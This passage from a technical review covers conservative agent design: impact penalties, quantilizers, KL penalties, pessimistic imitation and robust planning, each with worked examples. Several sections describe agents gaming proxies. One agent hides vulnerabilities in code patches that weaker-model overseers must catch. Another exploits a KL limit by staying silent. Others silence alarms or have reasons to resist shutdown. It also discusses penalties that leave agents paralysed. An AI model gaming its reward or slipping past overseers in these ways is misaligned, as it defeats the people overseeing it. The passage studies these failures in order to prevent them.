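|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty, which counted every changed cell, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three static tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Some of AUP's results remain unexplained. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the grid worlds. As λ increased, the AUP agent first became more careful and then stopped moving.

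AUP needs value functions for its auxiliary goals, and nobody has these for an agent that edits code. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces them with scores from weaker language models, which act as overseers. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a baseline action, all counted as positive. The method adjusts λ as it observes losses.

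In one test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, and half the time it was told to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Without a penalty, 55% of the chosen patches were compromised and 29% solved the problem. With a penalty, the compromised share fell to the 5% target, and 14.3% of the chosen patches solved the problem. Always choosing the baseline, a minimal patch that was clean by design, would have solved 12%, so most of the safety came from choosing something close to the minimal patch. The method did better in a text adventure game, where it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing reward.

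These results don't show that the penalty protects unstated wishes. In the game, each overseer had instructions to watch for a particular kind of wrong, such as dishonesty, and the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, so somebody had to say beforehand what counts as a violation. The penalty also uses absolute differences, so it penalizes an action that the overseers consider better than the baseline as much as one they consider worse by the same amount.

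*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that see only part of the world. The agent compares the expected values of its auxiliary goals under its beliefs before and after an action. Low impact ranks above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for a side effect. Taken literally, this would stop an agent from making an omelette if any auxiliary goal required whole eggs. The paper proves bounds on failure when the agent learns its goals imperfectly, but these bounds cannot correct for a belief that omits a loss.

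### Failures and attempted repairs

Doing nothing isn't always safe. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent driving on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. If the baseline contains a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, and under AUP it may get a large one for steering normally. An expert could define a better default, such as following the road, but would have to do so for each kind of task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* argues that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it, which is reasonable if the agent is a bystander but not if it is driving.

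Offsetting is hard to remove because it is sometimes desirable. The agent should close the front door but should not put the vase back on the belt, and the stepwise baseline prevents both. Krakovna and colleagues instead run the baseline from the start of the episode and reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If the agent would need n steps to finish a future task and an agent that had followed the baseline would need n′, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. The agent therefore gains nothing by saving the sushi for later. In small grid worlds, an exact version avoided every side effect. A neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest world, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

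With this baseline, the agent again has a reason to undo the task's benefits, unless it keeps earning reward for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may outweigh real harms, that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal diagram to exempt the consequences of reaching the goal from offsetting. That would distinguish the vase from the door, but someone has to supply the diagram, and it isn't obvious how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal.

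Chaotic environments can paralyse the agent. If any movement changes next month's weather, every action has an enormous impact. Lowering the penalty's weight λ until the agent moves may also let it cause a hurricane, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a hurricane from ordinary changes in the weather. A better world model makes the problem worse, since the agent foresees more consequences. A coarser description of the world helps only if it leaves out the chaotic changes. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of particular futures. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the agent moves, moving incurs no penalty. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working implementation of this proposal in 2021.

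The penalty also discourages good changes. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. The penalty would also discourage the controller from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

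*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalizes only losses, which leaves the agent free to improve things but brings back the off-switch problem. Choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people value would help the plant, but the designer would again have to state the wishes that the penalty was meant to cover. An easier fix may be to treat a high penalty as a reason to ask. The plant's controller would describe the oxygen and let a person decide, though this would take up that person's time.

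### Errors that carry over into the penalty

An impact penalty addresses one part of preference uncertainty, the unstated wishes that things stay as they are. It relies on the stated reward for the task itself. In the disk-space example, one command can raise the alarm threshold and another can lower it again, so the penalty for raising it is close to zero. Deleting the backups incurs a large penalty. An agent with an impact penalty would therefore keep the backups but still silence the alarm without freeing any space.

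The penalty also relies on the world model to predict the action's effects and what would have happened otherwise. An agent may be able to learn part of this easily. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work on learning which actions are irreversible from the order of observations. But an agent that has never seen a vase break can't learn this way that broken vases stay broken.

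Overconfidence also lowers the penalty. The agent calculates attainable values by assuming it will pursue each auxiliary goal well, so a robot that overrates its skill at mending vases calculates little loss from breaking one.

Finally, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, which can differ from other people's. Suppose an agent gives its user a restaurant table that someone else had booked. The agent's own options hardly change, because it could easily change the booking back, but the other guest has nowhere to eat.

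## Quantilizers and KL penalties: staying close to trusted behaviour

Quantilizers and KL penalties both let an agent pursue its proxy but limit how far it departs from a base policy, a distribution over actions that its designers already trust, such as the things experienced employees do. For example, people who want a restaurant table almost never break into the booking system to get one. An agent that mostly does what people do would almost never do it either, even if its proxy rewarded the break-in and nobody had thought to forbid it.

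### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in 2015. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy value and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would take it. With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, though it still takes only actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

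*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to lower cancer rates. The agent could do this by giving people another fatal disease, but people so rarely do this that a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cut-off have Q(a) = 0. Actions above it have Q(a) = D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. An action that straddles the cut-off gets at most D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

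expected hidden cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × the base policy's expected hidden cost

The proof doesn't depend on which actions are costly or why the proxy misses the cost.

Suppose the base policy chooses among 1,000 actions with equal probability, and one of them causes 1,000 units of harm that the proxy doesn't measure. The base policy's expected harm is 1 unit. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses with equal probability among the 100 actions with the highest proxy values. If the harmful action is one of them, the agent takes it 1% of the time, for an expected harm of 10 units. Otherwise, the expected harm is zero. A maximizer causes 1,000 units of harm if the harmful action has the highest proxy value, which is quite likely if whatever makes the action harmful also raises its proxy value.

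Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden cost gets a higher expected proxy value. But a designer can't choose q from the limit alone, because the limit is always lowest at q = 1. Stuart Armstrong has described how if q is too large, the agent mostly picks mediocre actions, and if q is too small, the only actions left may be those that score well because they are harmful. If every action with a high proxy value is harmful, no q works and the designer needs a better proxy.

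Armstrong suggests arranging the task so that there is a safe way to do well. For example, an agent that has to make one paperclip, and gets no credit for a second, could start with steel and simple tools within reach. Many harmless plans would then score close to the maximum, and a quantilizer would probably pick one of them.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

The bound covers hidden costs but not hidden benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows for both. In its "robust reward problem", an action's true value is U(a) + I(a), where U is the proxy and I is an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. The base policy consists of human demonstrations, and its average implicit reward is at least −k, because a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but shouldn't keep making it. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest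 worst-case value over every I that meets the conditions.

The best strategy depends on how large the hidden gains and losses can be. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the proxy values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k = 1. Imitation then earns 50 on the proxy, a 0.1-quantilizer earns 95 and a maximizer earns 100. These are the lowest true values each could end up with:

| Possible hidden effects | Imitator | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
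|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | 49 | 85 | −900 |
| Losses up to 20, gains of any size | 49 | 75 | 80 |
| Losses up to 60, gains of any size | 49 | 35 | 40 |
| Losses and gains of any size | 49 | no limit | no limit |

In the first row, the quantilizer's guarantee is its proxy value minus k/q, or 95 − 10 = 85. The best q is about 0.14, which raises the guarantee to 85.9. In the next two rows, every action the agent might pick carries the full loss in the worst case. The quantilizer then loses as much as the maximizer and has a lower proxy value, so it is never the best choice. In the last row, only imitation guarantees anything.

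Hidden gains matter because the demonstrations reveal only an average. Suppose an agent learns from nurses, and its proxy is the number of patients seen per hour. Some nurses do harm by rushing and others do a lot of good by talking to patients, but the proxy measures neither effect. If the two effects cancel out, the demonstrations look harmless on average. A quantilizer that copies the fastest shifts keeps the harm from rushing but loses the benefit of talking to patients.

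If no action can hide a gain larger than c, the quantilizer's guarantee is

expected proxy value − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With c = 5, the guarantee for q = 0.1 falls from 85 to 40, which is worse than imitation. The best q rises to about 0.35, with a guarantee of about 70. So a designer who suspects that people do some good that the proxy doesn't measure should use a larger q.

Adding an imitation bonus to the proxy is not a substitute, because an agent that picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy value and base probability can still choose the worst one. In the example, all 1,000 actions are equally likely, so each gets the same bonus and the agent takes the one with the highest proxy value.

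Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, each with between 380 and 3,835 recorded human games. In one, a car had to reach a finish line and the proxy was how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward and the proxy was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent exploited the proxy and the quantilizers did better.

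The results were much weaker against imitation. The quantilizers substantially outperformed imitation only on the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, although the abstract reports that they outperformed the baselines. Hidden gains were impossible only in Pinball, so the theory favours quantilizing only there. But the theory assumes that the agent can sample from the true base policy, while Carey's agents had to learn its top fraction from a limited number of games.

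Quantilizing also reduces performance where the proxy is sound. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, says that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance.

### Many decisions in a row

Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and the base policy takes each one once in 1,000 times, so it takes all three once in a billion. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each step separately might take all three once in a million. Quantilizing can make a single step up to 1/q times as likely, and a sequence of n steps up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the increase to 1/q, but then the agent has to find the top fraction of all the plans the base policy might produce.

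Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, found a way round this for hidden costs that depend only on the current state of the world. Let Z(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same for the base policy. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

average proxy reward − η · (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states)

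where η is the most that the base policy's hidden cost could be on average. If the base policy has customer records open 1% of the time and the agent has them open 8% of the time, the ratio for that state is 8. If that is the largest ratio, the agent's hidden cost is at most 8η. So the largest ratio has the role of 1/q, and the whole expression is the agent's worst-case value.

Kosoy proved that, with the usual exponential discounting, the best policy can depend only on the current state, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize between actions. The method assumes a correct model of how actions change the state. It also misses harms that depend on the order of events, such as deleting a file before copying it, unless the state includes earlier events.

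### KL penalties

When developers train a language model with a KL penalty, the policy π maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here π₀ is the base policy, often the model before reinforcement learning. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the training program applies the reward at the end of an answer and spreads the penalty over its tokens, the word fragments the model writes one at a time. The penalty for each token is β times the difference between its log-probability under the new policy and under π₀.

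The algebra behind the entropic formula, with the signs reversed, also gives the best policy here:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / C

where C again makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that scores β points higher than another gains on it by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An answer with zero probability under the base policy stays impossible, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero.

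If all rewards lie within a range of B points, this formula implies a limit like the quantilizer's, because no answer can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before. With B = 1, that limit is about 7 when β = 0.5 but about 485 million when β = 0.05, which is too large to offer any useful protection.

A cap on the KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer because it limits only the average of log(π/π₀), not the ratio for each action. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base policy. In the example with 1,000 actions, another policy within that limit can take the bad action 43% of the time, for an expected hidden cost of about 430, compared with 10 for the quantilizer. The gap widens for rarer actions. If the base policy does something once in a billion times, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100 million, while the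 KL limit allows it about 13% of the time.

Some other measures of distance are even worse. For example, a limit of 0.1 on total variation distance lets an agent move 10% of its probability to the action with the highest proxy value, however rare that action was under the trusted behaviour.

The difference between quantilizers and KL penalties matters most when the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². Another policy can raise the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward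 and increases the KL divergence by only about 0.00015 nats. If those rewards are errors, the true value barely changes. A quantilizer would need a q of one in ten million to make the same shift.

If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, a weak KL penalty is enough for good outcomes. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models overrated, and found that producing it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats but the average reward by only about 0.02. But they think real errors probably aren't independent of the true value, and conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on imperfect rewards works as well as it does.

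The evidence from training is mixed. The penalty kept Xu and colleagues' summarizers from collapsing, but in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies exploited the language-model judge about equally at every penalty weight tried, from zero to 0.1. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some recent methods for tasks with checkable answers omit the penalty so that the policy can move further. Other work finds that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

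*ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual penalty penalises a policy for giving answers the base policy would rarely give, but hardly penalises it for dropping answers the base policy would often give. The policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts if the base policy already used them sometimes. Quantilizers have the same weakness, as the nurses example showed.

### When the base policy is a learned imitation

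So far the base policy has been the trusted behaviour itself, but usually only a model trained to predict that behaviour is available. If people take the bad action in the example 0.1% of the time and the model assigns it a 1% probability, the model's expected hidden cost is 10 instead of 1. A 0.1-quantilizer built on the model may take the bad action 10% of the time, so the bound on its expected hidden cost rises from 10 to 100.

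Training doesn't rule out this kind of error, because it makes the wrong divergence small. Suppose a person never takes some action and the model gives it a probability of 1%. Then KL(person ‖ model), which training minimizes, is 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an ideal learner has this problem. Its imitator assigns every computer program that might be producing the person's actions a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights as it observes the person's actions. Theorem 1 shows that once something unprecedented happens, some policy achieves a proxy value arbitrarily close to the maximum while staying near the imitator for the rest of the agent's life. The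 policy's total KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most about the length of the instructions needed to recognize the event, compute the proxy and specify the target value.

The proof pairs each program that might describe the person with a rival that behaves identically until the new event and then starts maximizing the proxy. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the rival's starting weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ times the original's, or about one in a million. The person's behaviour before the event doesn't change that ratio, because both programs predict it equally well. So when the event occurs, the imitator assigns a probability of at least one in a million to the person becoming a maximizer. An agent that does become one incurs a KL penalty of 20 bits, or about 14 nats, only once, because it then acts as the rival programs predict.

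More data about the person hardly helps. Some simple events stop being new as they appear in the data, but there are always others that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent with a lifetime KL limit can also imitate the person faithfully until a suitable event occurs, then use its whole KL allowance.

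A quantilizer is more robust here, but it can still fail. If the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to becoming a maximizer, an agent that chooses among whole lifetimes of behaviour with q = 0.1 would become one about once in 100,000 times. With q at one in a million, it could become one every time.

No computer could run the imitator in the theorem, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the model Mixtral-8x7B played the student. A classifier rated each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent got that rating as its reward. The base policy was Mixtral writing the teacher's lines. The agent's design kept its total KL divergence from this policy within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

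With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used up much of the allowance, but continuing it used very little because Mixtral then predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, the same strategy worked only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

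When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total KL allowance the same, the share of empty replies didn't fall, and it rose when the allowance was 20 nats. A low KL divergence *per token* is therefore not reassuring, because a single early departure from trusted behaviour can change everything that follows.

They also argue that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to conversations that the base policy would produce once in 22,000 times (e¹⁰). Nobody counted, but it seems unlikely that teachers in one of every 22,000 real conversations keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The experiment also does not test the theorem's assumption that policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe, since silence was simple for reasons other than maximizing the reward.

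### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator itself pessimistic. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, adapting an idea from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic reward-seeking agent. The imitator keeps a set of models of the person, all of which it considers plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums add up to less than one when the models disagree, and the imitator asks the person to choose with the remaining probability.

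Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, the second 30% of the time and the third never, and it asks the remaining 20% of the time.

If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent that stays within some KL limit of this imitator therefore stays within the same limit of the person. This also restores the bound in the worked example. The imitator gives the bad action a probability of at most 0.1%, so an agent that takes no action more than ten times as often as the imitator has an expected hidden cost of at most 10. When it is uncertain whether the person would ever take an action, pessimistic imitation rules it out, whereas ordinary imitation leaves the agent free to take it.

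The imitator ranks its models by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a parameter α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The chance that the true model is ever excluded is at most α divided by that model's starting probability. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator ask more questions. The questions become rarer over time, since the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time is finite.

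In a small simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It had 531,441 possible models of the human agent and α was 10⁻¹⁴, so the true model had at most a five-in-a-billion chance of being dropped from consideration. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which brought a request, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker, since its limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally likely.

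The guarantee requires the candidates to include a true model of the person, which is unrealistic for anyone more complicated than the simulated travel agent. Nobody has a practical version for large language models either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of imitators might approximate the set of candidates, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every plausible model.

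Designers can use quantilizers and KL penalties without knowing how the proxy is wrong. The same quantilizer limits both stolen tables and silenced alarms, even if its designers foresaw neither. But they do need to know how often the base policy takes rare and harmful actions, and records of behaviour are least informative about those. If 1,000 records of administrators clearing a full disk include no case of someone deleting the only backups, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that to 3%.

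The designers also have to assume that an action does no more harm when the agent takes it than when a person does. An administrator who starts compressing a database will probably notice an error message and stop in time, but an agent that copies the command exactly may miss the message.

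## Pessimism about the world model

A language model writing an essay has almost no uncertainty about its world model, because the state is the text so far and each action adds a token to the end. There is more uncertainty when something else responds to its actions. A user may reply unexpectedly, or a command on a server may change files the agent can't see. In the disk-space example, an agent that moves files to the second disk needs to know whether another program wipes that disk every night.

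### Planning against a set of transition probabilities

The standard framework is the Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and collects the reward r(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Robust planning replaces each estimated distribution over next states with a set U(s, a) of plausible ones. The worst-case value of a state is then

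v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

This version of the method comes from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). The formula takes no minimum over the reward r because the method treats r as known.

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui build the set from data by including every distribution that makes the observations likely enough. Suppose the second disk kept its files on 19 of 20 nights. The usual 95% region then includes wipe probabilities up to about 20%. If surviving files are worth 10 and lost files −20, moving the files there is worth 8.5 at the observed rate but only about 4 in the worst case, so a robust agent prefers a safe option worth 6. After 200 nights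 with 10 wipes, the region stops at about 8.6%, so the worst case rises to 7.4 and the agent moves the files. Planning this way takes little more computation than ordinary planning.

The formula takes little compute because it finds the worst case for each state and action separately, but this can also make it too pessimistic. In a variation on one of Grand-Clément's examples, a program wipes exactly one of two disks every night, always the same one, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent saves one file a night for 100 nights. If it picks a disk at random on the first night, checks the result, and then uses the disk that works, an average of 99.5 files survive whichever disk is faulty. But the formula uses the worst case for each disk separately, as if the program wiped both, so its worst-case result is zero files and the agent has no reason to check.

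A set that includes the link between the disks would fix this, but such sets are hard to work with. Grand-Clément shows that when uncertainties are linked, the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier, and that even computing the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A step-by-step formula is correct for every reward function only if the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states.

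### Learning from a fixed set of records

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from existing records, such as hospital data, and can't try anything new while it learns. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty at every step of planning:

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · V̂(s′) − Γ(s, a)

Here r̂ and P̂ are estimates from the records, V̂ is the estimated value of the next state, and Γ grows with the uncertainty about action a in state s. An agent that can explore often *adds* a bonus for uncertainty instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent then tries unfamiliar actions and finds out whether they are good. An offline agent would never find out, because it learns only from the records.

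The penalty guards against the optimizer's curse. Suppose the records contain one patient who got an unusual drug and recovered, and 400 patients who got the standard drug, most of whom recovered. Without a penalty, the unusual drug looks perfect. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for every drug, then the drug with the highest penalized estimate is worse than the best drug by at most twice the best drug's penalty, even if the data about the other drugs is poor. But if nobody in the records took the best drug, its penalty is large and the guarantee is weak. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions with many steps, and show that for an important class of problems, no method could do much better with the same records.

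The penalty should reflect how variable the outcomes are. A crude penalty for a task with H steps and n relevant records is about H/√n, which is 10 when H and n are both 100. If the future return has a standard deviation of 5, a penalty based on the variance is about 0.5, ignoring constants and smaller terms. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends the variance-based penalty because the crude one is overly pessimistic.

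Recent experiments cast doubt on whether offline agents need an explicit penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) starts with a choice between two slot machines. The records show that one pays out half the time and contain nothing about the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays the known machine forever. The paper's agent maximizes expected reward over an ensemble of world models and can change its behaviour as it learns, so it tries the unknown machine for a while and then commits to the better one. The agent loses a little reward if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

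Across 33 standard datasets, mostly of simulated robots, the agent performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on 7. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor. It still uses uncertainty, but only to stop imagining a future once the models disagree too much. The result depends on mistakes being tolerable, since the agent learns about the second machine by playing it. An agent can't safely find out whether a command deletes the only backup by running it.

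Pessimism and exploration can also work together. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) describe a controller that keeps a set of models of how a vehicle moves. It carries out only plans that stay within the safety limits and return to a known safe region under every model in the set. Among these, it looks for a plan that would reach an informative state under at least one model. The controller learns from that state if the vehicle reaches it, and from the deviation if it doesn't. With high probability, the vehicle stays safe throughout and its performance becomes nearly optimal in finite time. They tested the method on car racing and drone navigation. The designers have to supply the reward, the safety limits, a safe starting region and a bound on how irregular the vehicle's motion can be.

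### Cohen and Hutter's agent

Robust planning assumes that the agent already knows every transition approximately. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that an agent could acquire this knowledge only by visiting the very failures it is supposed to avoid. They design an idealized agent that doesn't need it. Each of its world models takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, together with the next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation *and the next reward*. At every step, the agent does the following:

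1. It updates the probability of each world model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β.
3. It computes the expected discounted reward of each policy under each model it has kept. The lowest of these is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent selects the policy for which this is highest.
4. It decides whether to defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if its own pessimistic value is zero.

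In this invented example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can run an untested script or clear some temporary files.

| World model | Probability | Run the script | Clear the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script works | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The script is slow | 32% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The script destroys data | 8% | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.9, the agent keeps the top two models, whose combined probability is 92%. The script's pessimistic value is 0.7, so the agent selects the script. With β = 0.95, it keeps all three models. The script's value falls to zero, and clearing the files becomes the better plan, with a value of 0.5. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.8 in the models the agent draws. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, one of the choices Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent defers when that amount is below 0.3, or 15% of the time.

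### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it. They also prove that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor tends to zero, though this doesn't imply that it ever stops deferring entirely. Neither result gives a bound on how long this takes.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of a company's only backup. With probability at least

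1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w is the probability the agent initially gives the true world model, and c is a positive constant that depends on the event. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it.

The proof uses a twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. As with the rival programs in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, no evidence from before E can change the ratio c between the two models' probabilities. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin in its set of models, so any plan that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers another plan if one has a positive value, and otherwise it defers. The proof also has to limit the risk of a long run of misleading evidence against the true model. The chance that the true model's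 probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

The rival programs undermined the KL penalty by allowing the agent to do something unprecedented, whereas the twin gives the agent a reason not to.

The theorem requires β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves its starting probability, and the twin needs 20 extra bits to detect E. Then c is about one in a million. If w is 1%, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹⁰. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first might raise the true model's probability nearly to one, but 1 − β would still have to be about 10⁻⁸.

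At such levels of pessimism, the agent may not be very useful. Michael Cohen (2020), in a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident in its safety. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah compares the approach with impact measures. Both try to prevent catastrophes without knowing what people value, and Shah doubts that such a method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. The twin also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so under the theorem the agent is as reluctant to cause an unprecedented cure as an unprecedented catastrophe.

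The guarantee covers only the action that immediately causes E. Taking an action that makes E likely next month is also an event, but predicting that event may take more computation than recognizing E, so the theorem may not cover it.

A second gap is that the mentor may complete what the agent's choices have made possible. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will therefore eventually become 99% sure that they don't, which would probably never happen if they did. But if β is very close to one, the safety theorem implies that the agent is unlikely to take the action that convinces the observer. Both results can hold only if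 the mentor usually takes that action, after the agent's earlier choices have nearly convinced the observer. So designers need a mentor they can trust in situations the agent has created, including ones the mentor would never have reached alone.

### Assumptions and computing cost

The theorems require the true world to be among the agent's world models and the true mentor among its models of the mentor. Otherwise, every model the agent keeps could share an error. For the safety theorem, the world models must also include the twin for each event the designers care about. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, so the designers need an upper bound on how hard the event is to recognize. Only the performance results require true rewards to stay above some positive minimum.

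The first assumption would be fairly safe if the set contained every model that a computer could in principle simulate. But no computer could run an agent that considers all of them, and a set small enough for an agent to use probably leaves out the true model of the world.

Planning also requires an infeasible amount of computation. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines every possible history up to a horizon. With ten actions, ten possible combinations of observation and reward, a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are 10⁹¹⁸ histories. The algorithm also takes a new minimum at every step, while the agent's definition takes one minimum over whole plans. In the two-disk example, a plan that checks the first night's result saves at least 99 files under either model, but the algorithm assigns it a value of zero and defers.

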